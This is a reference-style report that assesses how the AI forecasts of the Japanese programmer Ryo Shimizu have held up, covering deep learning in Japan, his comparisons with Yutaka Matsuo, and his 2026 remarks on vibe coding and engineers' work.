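# Ryo Shimizu's AI forecasts and how they have held up

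## Who is Ryo Shimizu, and which of his statements count as forecasts?

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, entrepreneur and writer on artificial intelligence who goes by shi3z online. He founded the software company UEI in 2003 and later Ghelia, which builds AI systems for other businesses. Since the mid-2010s he has explained AI to general readers and told them, with varying precision, where he thinks it is going. Some of his statements are forecasts that readers can now check against events, but many are not.

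### Career and books

Shimizu comes from Nagaoka, in Niigata prefecture, and entered university in 1994. According to nippon.com's author profile, *Shimizu Ryō*, he helped develop the operating system for Microsoft's next-generation game console while a student at the University of Electro-Communications. He joined the internet company Dwango in 1998 and served as vice president of its North American arm until he set up UEI. In 2005 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese state body, gave him its "genius programmer/super creator" designation.

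Shimizu told the interviewer 鷲尾 (Washio), in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will make the age in which every industry turns to AI"), that in some 14 years of running UEI he had learned he could not manage an organisation of more than 20 people. UEI by then had about 130. He decided to make something simply because he wanted to, a handwriting tablet called enchantMOON, and several companies offered to collaborate, including Sony's research arm, Sony Computer Science Laboratories. UEI and the Sony laboratory set up Ghelia as a joint venture in June 2017, with Shimizu as president and chief executive. Ghelia's projects include a ten-minute test, built with the tutoring company Try Group, that estimates which school topics a pupil is weak in.

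His present role is a little less clear. DeveloperZine's 2026 interview, *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, introduces him as Ghelia's "founder" and as both an engineer and a business executive. "Founder" is his latest title on record, and it is not the same as chief executive. Washio's interview, from some years earlier, also lists a visiting research post in Jun Rekimoto's laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

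Two of his books matter most for his views on AI. Kadokawa published the first, 清水 (2016), *よくわかる人工知能* (*Yoku wakaru jinkō chinō*, roughly "Understanding AI"), in October 2016. It has 327 pages, is written for general readers, and includes a conversation with Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. (Matsuo (2017), *Yoku Wakaru Jinko Chino*, has the same short title but is a different book, an illustrated introduction that children can follow.) The second is 清水's *教養としての生成AI* ("Generative AI as general knowledge"), a Gentosha paperback. Its publisher's description opens with the arrival of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, so the book came out after them.

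Shimizu also published shorter pieces between the two books. nippon.com, which covers Japan for foreign readers, has one article by him, dated 12 April 2017, about two months before Ghelia was founded. So his readers have mostly been curious non-specialists, along with business readers and, lately, working software engineers. This affects his wording, because people writing for non-specialists tend to leave out the conditions and thresholds that would make a prediction easy to judge.

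### The technology he was writing about

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data so that they learn useful features themselves. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to tell cats from dogs, engineers feed it a labelled photograph, compare its output with the label, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this, perhaps millions of times. Layers near the input come to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to ears and muzzles. In older systems, programmers had to pick out such features by hand.

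*刊行にあたって*, the preface to a Japanese deep-learning textbook, was published in 2017, a year after Shimizu's first AI book. It describes deep learning as able to extract regularities from more data than any person could handle, but only on a limited range of problems and without a human's general flexibility.

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment), picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. 甲斐 (Kai), in *教育現場での「生成AI」活用入門*, an introduction for teachers, calls the result a statistically plausible reply. That is a fair description of the mechanism but a poor guide to how much it can do. ChatGPT made these models famous in 2022. In July 2025, *巻頭言* (2025), the foreword to an issue of Mitsubishi Electric's technical journal, said that AI already outperformed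 people in many fields, including image recognition and translation.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, which can move a forecast by decades. One person may accept a system that passes every written exam, while another may require it to hold down a job for a year. Where Shimizu gives his own definition, his forecasts should be judged by it.

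The singularity goes further than AGI. It is a supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself, and Japanese debate in the 2010s often put it in 2045. The 2017 textbook preface describes a version in which AI completely overtakes humanity and people live on under its protection, which the preface calls frightening and does not accept. A machine could match people at most intellectual work without being able to improve itself, so a forecast of AGI by a given year is not a forecast of the singularity.

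The meaning of "AI" has shifted, which makes Shimizu's old statements harder to judge. Sadao Kurohashi of the National Institute of Informatics, interviewed in *AIの歴史と未来特集* (2025), said that AI is not easy to define because systems with what he called real cleverness, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are so recent, and people's earlier idea of AI was rather vague. When Shimizu wrote "AI" in 2016, he was thinking of the software of that time, when the big public event was a computer beating professional Go players. Reading today's systems into the word may give him credit or blame he did not earn.

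### Sorting forecasts from everything else

A forecast is a dated statement about the future, specific enough that later events can show it right or wrong. Shimizu talks about AI at length in Washio's interview, but almost nothing he says there meets that definition. The interview is undated, though it can't be from before October 2020 because it mentions an investment in Ghelia from that month.

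Shimizu has said that AI can make management judgements from a company's profit-and-loss statement and balance sheet, and that with enough data it can make them more accurately than a person. This is a capability claim, a statement about what AI can do at the time of speaking, so it should be judged against the systems of that date. It is also vague. On a narrow reading, a program that predicts which firms will go bankrupt might satisfy it, but that program's success is no evidence that AI can decide whether to close a factory.

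He also said it was certain that AI 「大きく変えうる」 the world. The verb ending *-uru* marks a possibility, so he was certain only that AI *could* change the world greatly, and nothing that happens afterwards could refute that. An English translation might easily turn this into a much stronger statement, "AI will certainly change the world greatly". Japanese has many endings like this, so his original wording has to appear next to any translation.

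Shimizu also discussed his own business in the interview, saying that Ghelia had planned to launch a consumer product early in the following year but that the pandemic had forced a change of plan. That schedule was an intention rather than a forecast, and he had already dropped it by the time he mentioned it. The headline, about making an age in which every industry turns to AI, is a slogan without a specific industry, date or amount of AI.

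Advice is harder to separate from forecasts, because it often contains one. The headline of DeveloperZine's *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」*, the second part of the 2026 interview, translates as "The AI age needs engineers who can think of something to do for somebody." A recommendation cannot come true or fail to come true, but this one assumes that writing code will make up a smaller share of the job. If Shimizu states that assumption outright, with enough detail to check, the assumption counts as a forecast, though the recommendation does not.

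This report counts a statement as Shimizu's forecast only if he wrote it himself or said it in an interview as his own view. Kadokawa advertised the 2016 book as an early look at the future of 2025, but that is the publisher's wording, not a dated prediction by Shimizu. The book's blurb also mentions researchers from Toyota, the University of Tokyo and supercomputer development, so a prediction in the book may belong to one of them. The claim in one heading of Washio's interview, that AI adoption starts in business-to-business sales, comes from Makoto Saito, Ghelia's chief operating officer.

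### Marking a forecast

Judging each forecast requires its date, Shimizu's wording with a translation, what he said would happen and by when, and what did happen, with a source for the outcome. Each forecast then receives one of five verdicts, as of December 2026.

- *Came true*: the event he described happened by the date he gave.
- *Partly came true*: a substantial part of it happened by then, or all of it happened but late.
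- *Did not come true*: the date passed without the event, and the event has not happened since.
- *Not yet due*: the date still lies ahead.
- *Cannot be checked*: the wording is too vague, or nobody has measured the outcome.

A deadline given as a year runs to 31 December, which slightly favours the forecaster. A forecast with no deadline, such as "Computers will one day do X", can never fail. If the event has plainly happened, the verdict is "came true". If it hasn't, and the surrounding text gives no time horizon, the verdict is "cannot be checked". This rule favours Shimizu, so a success of this kind deserves less credit than one with a date.

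Whether a forecast came true can depend on how its wording is interpreted. Suppose a writer had said in 2016, "AI will do most office work by 2025." (Shimizu did not say this, and the figures below are also invented.) A survey at the end of 2025 finds that 60 percent of offices use AI for something, that AI can produce an acceptable first draft for 55 percent of the kinds of task office workers do, and that it accounts for 12 percent of the hours of work. The forecast came true if "most" means most offices, and arguably if it means most kinds of task, provided a first draft counts as doing the task. If it means most hours of work, the forecast missed by a wide margin.

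The last reading is the natural one because the sentence is about work getting done, not offices owning software. So the verdict is "did not come true". The writer did get the direction right, which many people in 2016 may not have. That deserves a sentence of comment but doesn't change the verdict, because "more than now" is much easier to predict than "most".

Suppose AI's share of the hours passed one half in 2029. Someone marking the forecast again that year would have to write "partly came true, four years late". A stricter marker would leave the earlier verdict unchanged because the date was part of the forecast. That view has some merit, since a company that had cut its office staff in 2025 because of the forecast would have been in serious trouble. Stating the delay next to the verdict lets readers apply the stricter rule if they prefer it.

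### Limits of the record

Even careful marking of forecasts as right or wrong leaves out how confident the forecaster was. The standard test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that about 70 percent of the things the forecaster calls 70 percent likely should happen. A common way to score individual forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 60 percent scores 0.16 or 0.36, so the outcome affects the more confident forecaster's score more.

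This kind of scoring doesn't work on a sentence that only says something "will" happen. Treating "will" as 100 percent would give every miss the worst possible score of 1, which is harsh on someone writing ordinary prose. Treating it as 80 percent would mean grading Shimizu on an invented number. This report therefore gives his forecasts verdicts but no score. A simple count of the verdicts would mislead, because safe and daring predictions would count equally.

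The surviving texts may also be a poor sample of what he predicted. The National Diet Library keeps his books, but there is no complete record of a decade of talks and online posts. People are more likely to repeat a prediction that turned out well, or spectacularly badly, than one that was slightly off. Editors also choose which parts of an interview to print, and usually put the boldest line in the headline. Only a handful of his forecasts can be dated, so two or three missing ones could change the assessment of his record.

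Finally, Shimizu has had money at stake. He ran UEI while writing about deep learning in 2016 and early 2017, and from June 2017 he ran Ghelia, whose income depended on businesses deciding they needed AI. Washio's interview appeared on the website of Globis Capital Partners, which had invested in Ghelia in April 2020, and the investor's representative took part. Such a founder has an obvious reason to expect large effects soon. He also has customers who will notice if the effects don't arrive, and Saito said in the same interview that Ghelia brings engineers to its first meeting with a client so that it can say early what it can and cannot do. This stake is a reason to give little weight to his general enthusiasm for AI. The stake matters much less for a forecast with a date and a definite outcome, because anyone can check the forecast without guessing at his motives.

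## What did he expect of deep learning in the mid-2010s, and what happened?

Only one of Shimizu's known pre-ChatGPT statements about deep learning is a testable forecast, and it came true. In spring 2017 he warned Japanese researchers that their way of studying language might become a dead end because of neural networks. He was also more pessimistic about Japan's position than Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo researcher who appears in his 2016 book, and he was closer to the truth. But there is no sign that he foresaw general-purpose language models, and Matsuo told audiences much more about which jobs machines would take on.

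The record for these years consists of only one article from 2017 and one interview from about late 2020. Kadokawa's description of *Yoku wakaru jinkō chinō* contains no specific prediction in Shimizu's own words, so the book is not assessed here. No dated forecast has turned up from his columns or blog either, though he may well have made some there.

### A warning to language researchers

The article is almost certainly *Deep Learning’s Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, because its date and subject match those of the only piece nippon.com lists under his name. The Japanese original came out on 30 March 2017.

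Shimizu divided AI research into three generations, using his own scheme. The first was Alan Turing's broad idea of thinking machines, including neural networks. The second was signal and information processing, where he estimated that more than 90 percent of AI researchers worked. The third was deep learning, which became practical once computers were fast enough. He wrote that most of Japan's resources went into language processing and machine translation, and that second-generation researchers were trying to work out the structure of language to recreate it.

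For example, the Japanese sentence *Zō wa hana ga nagai* means "elephants have long trunks", or more literally "as for elephants, trunks are long". A translation program in this tradition splits the sentence into words, marks the elephant as the topic and the trunk as the subject, and builds an English sentence from that analysis. Programmers have to supply rules or statistics for each step, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Google's neural translation system, introduced in November 2016, skipped this analysis. Engineers trained a network on a huge number of sentences paired with translations, without telling it what a topic was.

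Shimizu wrote that the improvement had stunned Japanese researchers. He warned that they risked "continuing down a dead-end road" unless they accepted that Google might have found a radically better method.

This forecast *came true*. ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks that learned from text, without hand-written grammar. In *AIの歴史と未来特集*, Sadao Kurohashi credited such systems with real cleverness, which he distinguished from the merely quantitative cleverness of a supercomputer. His employer, the National Institute of Informatics, now has a research centre for large language models, so at least some of Japan's language researchers did change their approach.

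Shimizu deserves moderate credit for this. He set no deadline, and a strict reader could object that a "possibility" can never turn out wrong, though the hedge may be the translator's. Google had also released its system some months earlier, so he was extrapolating from a success that anyone could try for free. But not everyone he was addressing found it obvious. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had asked him to help plan two sessions on deep learning for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's meeting in June 2016. During a discussion of titles, one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its name.

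Most of the article is about things that had already happened, such as the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the go champion Lee Sedol, 4–1, in March 2016. Shimizu didn't say what deep learning would be able to do next, which industry would change first, or when. That makes the article hard to fault, but a manager reading it in 2017 would have learned little about what to prepare for.

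### Japan's place

Shimizu wrote that hardly any Japanese university or research organisation had a dedicated deep learning researcher, and that many of the professors leading new programmes were close to novices in the field. Both statements describe 2017 and are not predictions. His only statement about the future was a hope that the money Yahoo Japan, Dwango, Preferred Networks, Toyota and FANUC were putting into AI would bring "real dividends in the near future". If treated as a forecast, this would be marked *cannot be checked*, because he didn't say what would count as a dividend or how soon to expect one.

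Matsuo was much more optimistic. "In deep learning, Japan still has a great chance to compete," he said in *Japan could take global lead in artificial intelligence, expert says* (The Japan Times, 2016). He probably also wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (nippon.com, August 2015), since its author had set up an AI teaching programme at the University of Tokyo. That article conceded that Japan was in a second group far behind the leaders, but said it had the people to catch up. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had 3,000 members, against 5,000 to 6,000 in the global association.

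If Shimizu's 90 percent figure held for Japan, fewer than 300 of the 3,000 society members worked on anything but second-generation methods. That count is rough, because not every member is a researcher and the 90 percent was itself an estimate. Matsuo counted everyone with a background in AI as a strength, including the students of the 1980s who had become professors after the state's Fifth Generation computer project. Shimizu, however, thought professors who had spent their careers on older methods were part of the problem.

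Japan did stay behind. IPA, the agency that had once honoured Shimizu as a programmer, wrote in the foreword to its *AI白書2019* ("AI White Paper 2019") that the country was far behind the United States and China, and that practical use of AI had not spread much beyond a few leading industries. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Japan produced no foundation models between 2019 and 2023, against 182 from the United States and 30 from China. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The count of zero is too low, since Preferred Networks released a language model called PLaMo-13B in September 2023, but adding a few missing models would barely narrow the gap.

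It is harder to judge whether Shimizu was right about the cause. *从“先驱”到“跟不上步伐”* (Liu, Pan and Yan, 2025), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, described a long stagnation in Japanese AI research after the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its goals. That is closer to Shimizu's account than to Matsuo's. But a shortage of money or computing power could explain the missing models at least as well as a shortage of specialists.

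The gap may have narrowed since then. In a July 2026 interview on archive.tw (2026), the interviewee said that Fugu Ultra 1.1, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, slightly outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Nobody could have said this about a Japanese system in 2017, though one such result doesn't put Japan level with the United States.

### Images, robots and language

Matsuo's forecasts were bolder than Shimizu's and more useful to a business. His talk in Matsuo and Namikawa's *Professor Matsuo, which way will the future of AI and advertising go?* (2017) appeared two months before Shimizu's article. He started with images, where the best systems' error rate had fallen from just under 16 percent in 2012 to 4.3 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1 percent. He then discussed movement, which robots could now improve by practising, and then language.

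He expected machines that can see to take over work in farming, construction and food processing, and imagined almost fully mechanised tomato farms that Japan could export whole. He also expected deep learning itself to become a commodity, so that the lasting advantage would lie in data and hardware. Since Japan was strong in hardware, he thought it could "establish a dominant position".

Matsuo had been making this case for some time. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) reported that he distinguished "adult AI" from "child AI" at a Tokyo conference. Adult AI looks clever because people have collected data for it and programmed what to do with it, and Google and Amazon were already far ahead in this area. Child AI recognises things and gets better at moving, as a small child does. He thought child AI suited labour-intensive industries such as manufacturing and would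 probably have a larger market than adult AI, which companies mainly used in sales, marketing and advertising.

The commodity part held up well, at least for a few years. In Washio's interview, Shimizu's colleague Makoto Saito said that many kinds of algorithms were already public and that data quality decided who won. Progress in robotics was slower. Matsuo Lab slides for an April 2022 government panel included a tidying robot and self-operating construction machinery as examples of learned movement, but listed self-driving among the things AI still learned badly. The slides also showed Japan behind other countries in the share of companies actively adopting AI. That share is a fairer test of Matsuo's claim than a count of foundation models, which has little to do with factories or farms, and by 2022 Japan was not dominant on this measure either.

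On language, Shimizu's simpler account, in which a network improves by learning from countless examples, was closer to what happened than Matsuo's. Matsuo tied progress in language to progress in vision. He thought a system that could turn a sentence into an image, and the image into a sentence in another language, would be translating by meaning. This was reasonable, but Google's translation system learned from paired sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model before ChatGPT, learned from text alone.

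The 2015 nippon.com article also listed the lack of a language barrier among Japan's advantages, on the grounds that algorithms mattered in AI and language ability didn't. That was sensible enough for image recognition, but it has held up badly now that the leading systems learn from text and far more online text is in English than in Japanese.

### From go to the boardroom

By the time Washio interviewed him, probably in late 2020, Shimizu was running Ghelia and making larger claims. He compared the AI business to the internet in 1994, when companies were being founded to do business online and many people doubted that society would change so fast. He attached no date to the analogy, so this report does not judge whether it held up.

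His argument for AI's importance started from Go. He said that participants at AI conferences around the world were most astonished that a machine could win at Go, and less so that it could tell a dog from a cat. Winning required analysing a position, making a judgement and forming a strategy, and he argued from this that AI could also make management decisions.

AlphaGo's training shows why that step is too quick. DeepMind trained one network to propose moves, first on records of human games and then by having it play earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning from positions in those later games. Shimizu's 2017 article described the two networks as playing each other, which isn't quite right. This kind of training works because a computer can play millions of games and the rules settle who won each one. A company deciding whether to close a factory can't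 try it millions of times and compare the results. In 2026 the interviewee on archive.tw made the general point that AI advances fast wherever there are fixed rules and a score that is easy to verify.

Ghelia's own work supports the same conclusion. Saito said that to build its test for estimating a pupil's weak topics, the company needed several tens of thousands of pupils to sit specially written papers, because its client's existing data was not enough. Estimating weak topics is a narrow judgement, with answers that a teacher can mark. In its 2022 slides, the Matsuo Lab described the AI of the day as very powerful on a single, uniform task with plenty of data, but poor at tasks that contain other tasks. Running a company plainly contains other tasks. For management in general, then, Shimizu's claim overstated what the systems of 2020 could do.

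OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, some months before the interview. It could translate, answer questions and write passable prose, all by predicting text. Shimizu didn't mention it, but the interview was about a joint venture, so it is weak evidence of what he had overlooked. He didn't hint at such a system in his 2017 article either, where he treated translation as one task that a network had learned to do well. Few people could have predicted one that spring, since Google's researchers didn't publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until June.

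Matsuo noticed the change before ChatGPT made it famous. In *IT・AIの進化と地方再生*, the opening part of the April 2022 slides, he listed GPT-3 and foundation models among AI's recent advances, together with AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. He was only partly right about what came next. The slides also listed dialogue that involves carrying out work among the things AI learned badly, but today's models do a great deal of work through dialogue.

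Shimizu came closest to predicting ChatGPT when he described his own plans for Ghelia. The company would use its earnings from business customers to develop consumer products. He was considering a free service that anyone could use, like Google, and an expensive tool for a limited set of users, like Photoshop. He said Ghelia had been working on the expensive tool for some time, but people without knowledge of AI could not yet use it easily. About two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and open to anyone. Shimizu had not said what his free service would do, or that someone else would soon build one.

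## What has he said about ChatGPT-era AI, programmers' work and AGI?

Shimizu's most substantial known statement from the ChatGPT years is about programmers. In autumn 2026 he said that once AI writes the code, engineers are left with "being human", not their skill at implementation (turning a design into a working program). At least one leading AI company has said that AI now writes most of its code, but nobody can yet check whether the human qualities he named will be what engineers are paid for. No dated prediction by him about AGI or the singularity has turned up.

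### Language models after ChatGPT

His book *教養としての生成AI* dates from these years and very likely contains claims about what language models could and could not do. The verdicts here do not cover that book, and no dated claim from his online posts of the period has turned up. This is a serious gap because it was easy to be wrong then. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, so a fair remark about what the models couldn't do might be out of date within four months.

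The 2026 interview comes from AIdiver, a magazine about AI, and DeveloperZine reported on it in two parts. DeveloperZine's editors wrote in their introduction to the first part that AI had gone beyond prototypes and could write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes. Because the wording is theirs, the claim does not count as Shimizu's.

The claim is plausible for its date, depending on what "clone" means. The core of a spreadsheet is a grid of cells, a parser that reads formulas such as =A1*2, and a record of which cells depend on which, so that a change to A1 updates its dependent cells in the right order. Programmers have built this many times, and a 2026 model can do it quickly. A clone that opens any Excel file and reproduces Excel's hundreds of functions, including the old error of treating 1900 as a leap year, is a far bigger job.

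### Vibe coding and general education

The editors used the spreadsheet as an example of how much vibe coding had advanced since the term appeared in February 2025. Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what you want, without reading the code it writes.

The headline of the first part attributes to Shimizu the view that general education (*kyōyō*) is "a technique for reducing tokens". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge developers by the token. The headline probably means that an educated person can get a good result from an AI with fewer words and fewer failed attempts.

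Someone who knows bookkeeping and someone who doesn't can both vibe-code a program to keep a shop's accounts, but the first will have much less to correct. That person can ask for a double-entry ledger in one sentence, while the other will describe at length money coming in and going out, and may discover weeks later that the program has counted a bank loan as sales.

This is a reasonable claim about working with the AI of 2026, but it may not hold for later models. If a model prompts the shop owner to say whether any of the money is borrowed, the owner doesn't need the education to think of mentioning it, and models could get better at raising such questions. The owner would still have to understand the question, so general education would keep some of its value, though perhaps not for the reason in the headline.

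It is also unclear how much knowledge of code still matters. Soon after the term "vibe coding" appeared, the programmer Simon Willison argued that it didn't cover all programming with AI. By May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) described a "disturbing realization" that vibe coding and agentic engineering, the professional use of AI agents to build software, had started to converge in his own work. This fits Shimizu's view that implementation matters less than it did. But Willison is an experienced programmer who can often tell when a result looks wrong, so his case doesn't show that a beginner would do as well.

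### What engineers have left

According to DeveloperZine's summary of the second part of the interview, writing programs used to be most of an engineer's role, but this is no longer true, and people now spend more time waiting for AI to finish writing code. The summary also describes an engineer's value as moving to psychology, general education and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking.

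The Japanese verb for "moves", 移る (*utsuru*), is in a form that can mean either "is moving" or "will move", so Shimizu was either describing 2026 or making a forecast with no deadline. The summary also contains two claims, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

The first claim, that writing code is no longer most of the job, has some support. Anthropic has said that its AI model, Claude, writes most of the company's code.

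Anthropic is not a typical employer, though, and it sells the product it was describing. The share of code is also different from the share of working time, because an engineer who writes only a small part of the code by hand could still spend most of the week on that part if it is the hard one.

His second claim is about what replaces coding. The headline of this part describes engineers who can think of something to do for somebody, and his reasoning seems to be that when software is easy to make, the scarce skill is noticing what would help. For example, a clinic receptionist might spend an hour each morning copying appointments from emails into a calendar, and never complain because it hasn't occurred to anyone that a computer could do it. An engineer who notices, and cares enough to act, can now have an AI build the tool in an afternoon. The empty can presumably stands for this sort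 of unrequested help.

The argument is attractive, but it may also imply that engineers lose their advantage. Psychology, general education and kindness are not engineering skills, and the receptionist may have more of all three than the engineer. If making software really takes only a description of what you want, the receptionist can provide that, and the value moves away from the engineer. Engineers keep it only if they still know something about software that other people don't, which brings back some of the technical skill Shimizu played down.

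His statement about where value moves, read as a forecast, *cannot be checked*. He gave no date, and testing it would require something like comparing engineers' pay or promotions with some measure of their kindness. The claim about coding describes the present, so it gets no forecast verdict. It is probably accurate for Anthropic but unproven for the profession as a whole.

It is hard to say whether the interview marks a change of mind. In about 2020 Shimizu stressed that AI could make management judgements, and in 2026 he stressed what remains for people. This shift in emphasis is the closest he has come to revising his view without saying so, and the dated record contains no announced revision. The two views are compatible, since AI might read a balance sheet better than any manager and still not notice the receptionist. This comparison does not cover his earlier advice on learning to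 program.

### AGI and the singularity

No definition of AGI by Shimizu has turned up, nor any year he predicted for AGI or the singularity. The closest remark found is in the 2017 article *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, which said AlphaGo had dethroned humanity in "one of the few remaining arenas where it ruled over artificial intelligence". He probably meant games, since in March 2016, when AlphaGo won, no program could write a decent school essay or tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. The wording may also partly be the translator's. The article traced AI back to the wish to build machines with humanlike intelligence, but his scheme of three generations ended with deep learning and did not include a fourth for AGI.

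Dated predictions about AI were common in Japan at the time. The best known date was 2045, from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Dentsu-ho reported in November 2015 that awareness of this date had probably grown rapidly in Japan over the previous year or so. The magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan had opened 2015 with a special feature subtitled "30 years to the singularity?". Introducing the feature in *人類とICTの未来*, 塚本 (Tsukamoto, 2015) argued that if computers could surpass human intelligence at all, they would necessarily go on to speed up science and technology. Biz/Zine, reporting on an August 2016 business event, wrote that people expected AGI to be complete around 2030.

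Shimizu published his first AI book two months after that event, so he almost certainly knew about the debate. He gave no date in the 2017 article, which leaves no forecast here to assess and no revision to trace, but doesn't mean he rejected the idea.
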